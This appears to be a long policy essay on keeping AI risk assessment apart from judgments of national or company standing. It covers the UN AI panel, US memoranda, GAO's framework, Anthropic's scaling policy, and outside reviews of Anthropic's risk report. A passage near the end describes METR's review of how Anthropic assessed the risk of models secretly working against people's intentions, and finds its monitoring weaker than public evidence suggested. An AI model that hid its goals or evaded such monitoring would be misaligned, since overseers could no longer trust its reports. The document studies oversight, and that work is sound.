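The panel has applied its rule against prescribing policy fairly loosely. It suggests that building national safety institutes may help, as may a Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. These suggestions are mild, but the second supports a plan by the head of the organisation that hosts the panel.

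### Who checks the panel?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not shown that it is independent. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth, but doesn't give the amounts or conditions. The public can't see its members' declarations of interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Each donor country has a national on the panel and Germany has two, but the United States and China also have two each, and neither is on the donor list.

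The critics say that none of this is evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they are hardly opposed to the whole idea. They also object to the panel's evidence. The panel warns that companies design many of the safety tests for their own models, but then relies heavily on scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. An assessor with no national stake can still pass on the bias of its sources.

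When governments founded the UN's AI panel, they couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resolution did not specify how the panel would make its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate panel, member governments decide those rules and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel is freer to publish awkward findings, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. Governments also remain suspicious of one another. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

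The international groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and advises UK AISI, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel's focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research of some of its most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but want the panel to explain how it chose its topics. The panel has time to do so before its first full report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

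### Two offices in Washington

President Biden tried a clearer division in October 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). He told the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to lead voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful behaviour by models acting on their own. He told the director of the National Economic Council, who coordinates economic policy in the White House, to study America's competitive position.

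The economic study could cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity, and was to recommend policies to protect the American advantage. The institute would report to the president at least once a year on what it had found, whether the risks needed action and how good its methods were. This split was sensible because testers, who need to know how to attack a network, know little about the supply of capital. It also gave the policy recommendations to a political office, where readers would expect them.

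The separation was incomplete, however. Biden also asked the institute for ways to measure general abilities in science, mathematics and programming, which are as useful for ranking models as for assessing danger. He justified building test facilities partly by calling them essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". Neither assignment mentioned comparing American models with Chinese ones, but when DeepSeek released R1 three months later, officials wanted that comparison, and the testers were the ones who could make it.

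The officials who designed the split had little time to test it. The economic study was due in April 2025, three months after Trump took office, and the institute's first annual report was due that July, after the institute had been renamed. There seems to be no published evaluation of how the split worked. Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and complained of "ideological mandates", but did not object to the division of labour.

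In the new version, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to analysing foreign AI that threatens American security or "strategic competitiveness". He did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary or give CAISI a role in it. The memorandum thus made foreign threats and competitiveness a single subject for the intelligence agencies, four months before their director also took charge of keeping America ahead.

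### A ranking without any tests

The GAO framework of May 2026 entirely separates comparing countries from testing models. GAO's staff spent almost two years on it after four senators, two from each party, asked for a way to evaluate American competitiveness. It defines a country as competitive if it does at least as well as others in pursuing a chosen outcome, so the United States could be competitive without being first.

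After choosing the outcome, an analyst picks measures of science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy. The framework distinguishes drivers, which help to cause success, from signals, which show progress towards it. For example, research spending is a driver of AI development, and patents are a signal. An analyst who treated the two alike might advise a government to produce more patents when it needed more research.

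In GAO's example, policymakers want their country to export more AI, so analysts rank countries by their ability to influence global technical standards. Policymakers who cared about health care would get a different ranking, perhaps with a different country first. This gives policymakers a lot of power over the answer, but readers can see which question the policymakers asked. They usually can't see this in a headline claim that America leads in AI.

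GAO also tells analysts to consider the unwanted effects of developing and using more AI, such as higher demand for electricity, lost jobs and cyberattacks on AI systems. A country could suffer all of these whether it was ahead or behind, so GAO is right to keep them separate from the ranking. But considering these effects is very different from running CAISI's tests for hacking and biological weapons, and an analyst who followed the framework could recommend faster development without seeing the results of such tests.

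GAO has published a method and a worked example, but no verdict on which country leads. Nobody yet knows whether two teams using the method on the same question would rank the countries the same way.

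## Can an AI company judge its risks without judging its rivals?

Unlike the scientists on the UN panel and the auditors at GAO, an AI company sells models, and when it assesses the danger of its own model it also has to decide what to do while competitors work on theirs. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's beliefs about its rivals can decide whether it has to delay a dangerous model. Version 3.4 appears to be current, since the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was a risk report from August, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

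### Three promises about competitors

Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to increase further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models' effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

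One of Anthropic's promises applies if it has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Another promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' safety measures, as far as it can judge them, and delay until it does. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors is careless, or if one is careful but Anthropic can't see its safeguards. Suppose there are four such competitors, all of them safe, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of finding strong evidence of this for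 each. If those chances are independent, its chance of finding it for all four is about 41%.

The remaining promise covers individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Of the three promises, only this one doesn't require judging how close anyone is to a highly capable model.

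### If the company underrates its lead

In an invented example, Anthropic builds a highly capable model in January and needs six months to make a strong argument that the model is safe. Its nearest rival will build one in November. If Anthropic knows this, it has to wait until July, and it still releases its model four months before the rival builds one.

Now suppose Anthropic wrongly expects the rival to be ready in March. It has no clear evidence of a lead, so the promise doesn't apply and it can release the model in January without the argument. The public loses six months of safety work that there was plenty of time to do. The mistake becomes clear in March, when no rival model appears, but by then people are already using Anthropic's.

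The opposite mistake, overestimating its lead, hurts the company more than the public. If Anthropic expects the rival's model in November but it is ready in March, Anthropic waits two months, sees the model, stops believing it has a lead and may end its wait. It has lost two months of sales and, by its own account of the race, may also have lost some influence over how others build AI.

The promise is easier to escape than to trigger, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead for it to start but only a change of belief for it to end. Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or "significant", and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

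As in the marginal-risk example, the company gains here from overrating its rivals, even if it wants customers and investors to believe it is ahead. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so outsiders can now compare what it tells investors about its position with what it says in its risk reports. Somebody would notice if it claimed a long technical lead in one and no clear lead in the other.

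### A threshold met by expectation

On 9 November 2026, in the document it published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold for automating AI research, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a revised prospectus, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. As Zinner explains, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Both statements can therefore be true. But if a highly capable model is close, the promise to delay may soon depend mostly on whether Anthropic thinks it is ahead.

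Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a gap of a few months isn't clear evidence of a lead, the promise doesn't apply.

Anthropic still delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy allows such caution whatever competitors do. But Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, so Anthropic could end it at any time.

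Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because he measured it against the gap between companies. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looked instead at how long it would delay the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues during the pause, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier-advancing model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts have wide margins, but they show why a company's position in the race is a poor measure of caution, since the six-week delay may reduce Anthropic's lead more than the 14-day waits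 would and add less safety.

### Rules against using rivals as an excuse

Some of Anthropic's rules make it harder for the company to use competitors as an excuse. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must also publish an analysis of the competitive landscape, comparing its current and future models and safeguards with those of its rivals. It must explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

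The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the report also needs approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that can appoint some of the directors.

These rules separate the figures and add approvers, but the same internal experts draft the whole report. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so would presumably decide whether an argument had played a major role.

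A larger gap is that all these safeguards concern arguments about marginal risk, while the promise to delay depends on whether the company believes it has a clear lead. If Anthropic judged that the industry's absolute risk was not high, it could decide that it had no clear lead without publishing a landscape analysis or asking the board and trust to vote. That decision could release the company from its promise, yet it would get less scrutiny than a similar argument about marginal risk.

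### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic used to present its safety rules as independent of its competitors, although the rules had contained an escape clause from the start. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described them as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version of the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

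In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so the world could become less safe if one company stopped while others continued. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them alone.

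Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but point out that the rewrite changed the starting position. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors were lax, but it now begins with weaker promises that it will strengthen if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because the strict rule used to apply in that case and now does not.

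Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more practical defence in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can neither show that a risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. Anthropic could not rule out one such risk when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in such conditions would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would carry on.

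He also thought the old policy put "distortive pressure" on risk assessment. Crossing a threshold could force the company to pause, perhaps for years, so its staff had a reason to find that a model fell below it. That is a good argument against tying such a burdensome duty to a subjective judgment. Anthropic (2026) had itself said in February that showing a model had not crossed one threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". But the same argument counts against the new promise to delay, which depends on a judgment about the lead. If staff feel pressure to underrate a model they can test, they will feel at least as much pressure when judging a rival's model, which they can't test.

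In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the promises bind Anthropic to anything. He points out that they don't cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety measures. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. He also presumes that each company would decide for itself whether it had made a "strong argument". The obvious alternative is to give a government a veto over releases, but he recognises that the government could use the veto as leverage for other purposes.

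Williams and Freund were also negative about the new policy at first, but warmed to it. If Anthropic had kept its pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't". They prefer a company that admits it may not stop. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest unconditional promises that would be easy to keep. For example, Anthropic could promise to hold a board vote before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability, which it could do without estimating anyone's lead.

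### What the other rules do when a company is unsure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company lower its own requirements for a kind of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

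This clause is similar to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards, but it doesn't have to decide who is winning. If it can't confirm the facts, its own rules stay as they are. The requirement to stay safer than the other developer is weaker than it sounds, because a company can be safer than a reckless competitor and still be dangerous.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Because it set no test for when enough others had done so, an outsider could hardly show that it had broken this rule.

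Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a company that signs can do less testing and skip an outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks count as acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests of dangerous capabilities, and the company must know of no other difference that would make the new model riskier. The company also needs to know a lot about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which it usually will for its own earlier models but seldom for a competitor's closed model.

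| Rule | What the company must judge | If it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when in the lead | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | The promise to delay doesn't apply |
| Anthropic, with safe competitors | All such rivals can make strong safety arguments | The promise to match them doesn't apply |
| Anthropic, for single safeguards | A rival has a better safeguard at similar cost | The promise to try doesn't apply |
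| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Its safeguards stay |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Enough other developers have adopted similar protocols | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | The new model is no riskier than an accepted one | The company does the full assessment |

The right-hand column matters because companies will often be unsure. OpenAI's clause and the EU code give a company a reason to find out more about the other model, since the company gets no relief until it does. Anthropic has little reason to look under its own promises, because better evidence can only add to its duties. A company could also use the EU rule without knowing whether any rival was ahead, and a weak competitor would not lower the standard.

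### What companies choose to show

Companies rely on their own test results when they compare themselves with rivals, and readers mostly see the results the companies select. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding of Anthropic's documents, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A selection can mislead even if every number is right, as with DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks.

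When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it said that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while no other available model had reached 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and found that it scored about 10%.

OpenAI's figure came from a real test, but of an earlier version of the model with far more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. However, OpenAI had compared its own model, at the setting that used the most computing power, with other models as people ordinarily used them. By OpenAI's figures, o3 solved more than twelve times as many problems as any rival. With Epoch's score for o3, it would have been about five times as many. Drug companies could get a similar advantage in trials of competing drugs through their choice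 of dose.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. In OpenAI's test of whether models make up facts, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic was concerned by how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests, but found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most of its measures.

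Both companies thus published something unflattering about themselves, which is unusual in a comparison between competitors. Neither declared a winner, and both warned that the comparison was imperfect. Anthropic's staff, for instance, may not have got the best out of OpenAI's models, which they knew far less well than their own. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Two companies that test each other also have a reason to be lenient, because each knows the other will report on it.

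Rivals could in principle see danger in each other's models that a government tester would miss. But Anthropic's policy requires judging what a competitor will build next, which rivals can't easily do. They would learn little about that from testing a released model, and no company is likely to show an unreleased one to its main competitor.

### An outsider reads the company's report

An outside body that works with several companies might find that easier. In early 2026 the research group METR ran a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none of them had to see the others' secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

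METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic assessed the danger of misalignment, meaning that its models might secretly work against people's intentions, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. In one section, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring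 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers did a fairly light review and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check the reasoning but couldn't independently confirm what Anthropic said about its tests and monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text. They expected better terms in future because Anthropic had by then announced closer access for independent evaluators.

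The next review involved more access, and it shows how closely a company's risk is tied to its standing. Anthropic had written in August that leading indicators pointed to AI progress speeding up "by less than a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by that date.

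A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was to two. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable thing to keep from competitors. But a company's rate of progress is evidence of both how dangerous its next model may be and how far ahead it will be, so Anthropic can't hide its standing from rivals without also withholding evidence about risk from the public.

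Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, such as family ties or a shared home, but it doesn't rule out ordinary friendships. METR's willingness to disagree in public counts in its favour, but it would have trouble forcing Anthropic to answer a question the company wanted to avoid.

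### When companies speak for their country

Companies also make claims about national standing, often when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan. It wrote that America led in AI but that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and warned that without that freedom the race with China was effectively over. These claims may have been sincere, but granting the requests would have saved OpenAI money and legal trouble even if China had been ten years behind.

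In its own submission that month, Anthropic used the same contest to support different requests. It asked for stronger government testing of models and tighter controls on chip exports. The request for testing is less self-serving because testing would burden Anthropic too, whereas export controls would mainly hold back its Chinese competitors.

By late 2026 Amodei was using America's lead as a reason for caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also argues that America has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland agrees that there is a lead but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress,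 which would probably require an agreement with China. The two could agree on the length of the lead and still disagree about whether it is enough, because they differ on how long it takes to make AI safe.

Companies know what their unreleased models can do, so they have evidence about national standing that outsiders lack. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to support its claims to the White House with tests that others could repeat. Anthropic's policy would partly remedy this if the company ever relied on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It would then have to describe its dealings with policymakers in the same report as its comparison with competitors, and readers could check whether it had told them and policymakers the same thing about who was ahead.

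## Which arrangements allow comparison and limit the pressure?

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. In 1956 its committee of expert advisers wrote in a letter that it doubted a reactor planned near Detroit could run there safely. The commission let construction go ahead and refused to publish the letter. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent and requiring it to publish its reports on proposed reactors.

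AI testers face a milder version of this conflict when they also have to judge how their own country or company compares with rivals. At least five arrangements might protect them while still allowing comparison. A government can split risk assessment and comparison between organisations, or between teams in one organisation. It can keep a single team and set the team's rules before any results come in. It can have assessors test models together with people who want the opposite answer, or bring in reviewers whom the assessed party neither chooses nor pays. Other fields have tried all five, with mixed results.

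### Separate organisations

One arrangement is to have one body estimate how dangerous AI models are and a separate body judge who is ahead. The risk assessor then doesn't have to defend a claim that its country leads, so it has less reason to choose questions that make its country look good or to soften its wording.

In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped having its safety regulators report to the manager who ran its reactor programmes, but the same commissioners stayed in charge of both groups. A few years later, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the commission that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in their 1957 estimate for a smaller reactor. The commission did not release the new study until 1973. The division that developed reactors also controlled most of the safety research, so the regulators depended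 on it for evidence.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over nuclear research and development. The law also gave the regulator its own research office. An AI risk institute would need something similar, because otherwise it would have to rely on tests run by others.

The split didn't completely change how the regulators behaved. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced them. Many of the regulators had come from the old agency.

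In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered a similar split for bodies that assess chemicals and other threats to health. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, urged agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but opposed giving the two jobs to separate institutions. Assessors in a separate institution would still have to make some choices that science can't settle, such as how to use tumours in rats given high doses to estimate the danger to people exposed to low ones.

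The committee also thought that assessors and regulators needed to talk to each other, because regulators have to know how far to trust an estimate and assessors have to know which options the regulators are considering. Separate bodies can have different priorities and slow each other down. In workplace safety, for example, one federal institute had recommended far more exposure limits than the agency that sets them had adopted.

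The committee proposed three measures instead of new institutions: written guidelines for the uncertain choices, a public assessment before each decision, and review of important assessments by independent scientists. Its argument applies only partly to AI. An assessor needs to know what rival models can do to estimate marginal risk, but it doesn't need to work with the people who announce that the country is winning.

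In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation, compared the scores that the White House budget office gave about 1,000 federal programmes in the 2000s for their purpose, planning, management and results. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored lower on average than agencies that only regulated or didn't regulate at all. This doesn't prove that splitting up the combined agencies would help, because the scores partly measure how well an agency satisfied the White House, and agencies with mixed duties may have harder jobs.

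Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which collected the government's income from offshore oil and regulated drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010, critics blamed this combination and the government split the agency into three. Carrigan found that the revenue and safety staff had worked largely apart, so their jobs were less likely to interfere with each other than critics assumed. He gave more weight to demand for more drilling from politicians and the public. If he is right, splitting an agency does little to reduce pressure from outside it.

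For AI, the main drawback of separating risk assessment from comparison is lost context. A risk institute that can't discuss rivals couldn't say whether attackers already had a tool as good as the model it was testing, and a comparison office without its own tests might have to rely on benchmarks that developers chose.

### Separate teams in one organisation

Two teams in the same building can share test results, computers and scarce experts, so they lose little context. The team that assesses risk has its own manager and report, and its pay and promotion don't depend on what the other team finds. This protects the report's wording and some choices of method from pressure, as long as the person in charge of both teams respects the division.

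Wall Street provides the best evidence. In the late 1990s, banks' analysts recommended shares in companies that their colleagues wanted as clients. Under a 2003 settlement, ten firms paid about $1.4 billion and had to separate analysts from bankers, with different managers and no analyst pay linked to banking income. Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that after the settlement, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to give those companies bad ratings, and analysts' recommendations became less informative overall.

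A risk team with similar protection might stop praising domestic models and still hesitate to call one dangerous. A barrier between teams also can't stop someone above them from withholding both reports, as happened with the Brookhaven study. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials say that officials at the American testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre could alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Dividing its staff into two teams wouldn't remove that danger, because both teams would have the same superior.

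### Rules fixed before the result

A single team can also commit in advance to its tests, the models it will compare, the wording of its conclusions and its publication date. CAISI fixed its benchmark suite before testing DeepSeek V4. Committing to the other three as well would make it harder to pick a weak rival, write a slanted headline or delay a report until an awkward moment has passed.

Medical research suggests such commitments can make a large difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, such as the quality of ordinary care in the comparison groups, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously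 chosen which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data.

American rules on the timing of economic statistics got an unwelcome jobs report published in 2025, but they didn't protect the official responsible for it. Under a 1985 directive, agencies announce in advance when they will release figures such as unemployment, and officials elsewhere in the government have to wait before commenting in public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the weak jobs report on schedule on 1 August, and President Trump fired the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. He said the numbers were rigged and gave no evidence.

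Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets rules for wording and reasoning at US intelligence agencies. It forbids analysts to shape their work for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". They have to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain any change from earlier judgments. Words for probability have fixed meanings, so "likely" means a chance of 55–80%.

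The rule about explaining changes would be useful in AI testing. Between May and July 2026, CAISI's estimate of the Chinese lag fell by two months. Under such a rule, CAISI would have had to say how much of that fall came from changes to its benchmarks.

A separate law requires national intelligence estimates to include the views of agencies that disagree. This protects a minority judgment from deletion, but only in the full document. In October 2002, the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons recorded dissents by named agencies. The public version named no dissenting agency and left out many of the caveats. A rule on dissent therefore needs to cover the summary and press release, which most people read instead of the report.

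Directive 203 has the same weakness as the rules on economic statistics. In April 2025 intelligence analysts concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, which undercut Trump's legal argument for deporting alleged members. According to the *New York Times*, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had pressed for the assessment to be rewritten so that it could not be used against her or the president. The analysts kept their conclusion. In May Gabbard removed the two officials who led the council that produced the assessment, and her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

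Fixed rules can also go out of date. A team that chose its comparison models in January might have to ignore a much better one released in March. If the team could update the list whenever it liked, the rule would do little to limit the pressure, so updates need a set timetable.

### Testing with an opponent

Two assessors with opposite interests can agree on a method, run the test together and publish one set of scores. Each has a reason to object if the other proposes a test that favours its own side, so this protects the choice of questions and methods better than a promise of neutrality does. UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 had less of this protection, because neither the UK nor the US had a reason to want the Chinese model to look good.

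The Cold War provides a better example. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. Many seismologists thought the American method, which estimated the size of explosions from distant tremors, overestimated those at the Soviet site. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with instruments close to the bomb, so both sides could check their usual methods against the same explosions. They agreed on rules for verifying the limit in 1990.

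The two governments had to negotiate for months before each would let the other's scientists near its bombs, and the exercise covered only explosions they had agreed to measure. AI testers would have similar trouble getting access to unreleased models. They might also refuse to share held-out questions, because the other side's developers could train on them.

Agreeing on measurements doesn't produce agreement about the future either. The Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger work through their disagreements. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. A joint Chinese and American team could probably agree on a score on a hacking test much more easily than on who will lead in 2030.

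### Reviewers the assessed party can't choose

An outside reviewer can check comparisons as well as estimates of danger. Since the assessed party neither picks nor pays the reviewer, it can't shop for a lenient one. The Gujarat pollution experiment is the strongest evidence that this independence matters, although it also gave auditors a bonus for accuracy. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers provide only some of this independence, because the company still controls access.

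Congress made accident investigators independent in 1974, when it took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation, whose rules and inspectors the board had sometimes needed to criticise. The board still uses the industry's technical knowledge by inviting aircraft makers and airlines to help establish the facts of an accident, but it writes the analysis itself. AI reviewers could similarly ask every developer how best to run its model, but let none of them write the conclusion.

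The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, would adopt part of this model by making the largest developers hire independent verification organisations to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risk well enough. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new official in the Commerce Department would license these organisations. They could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. GAO would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry.

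The developer would still choose and hire its verifier from the licensed ones, so a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one. The new official would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. But according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, only a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post and lets the Commerce Secretary fill it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

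Verifiers might have to make some comparisons under the bill, even though it doesn't require them to rank anyone. Part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons or cyberattacks only when that help is "not otherwise publicly available". A developer could therefore argue that its model's help no longer counts once a foreign company has released an equally capable open-weight model. The verifier would have to test the foreign model to check this, and the developer would gain if the verifier overrated that model's capabilities.

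Reviewers check work that already exists, so they usually arrive too late to influence which questions an assessor asks. A review also has little effect if the assessor can keep it secret. Congress recognised the problem of secrecy in 1957, when it made the reactor advisers publish their reports.

### The bills that would put CAISI into law

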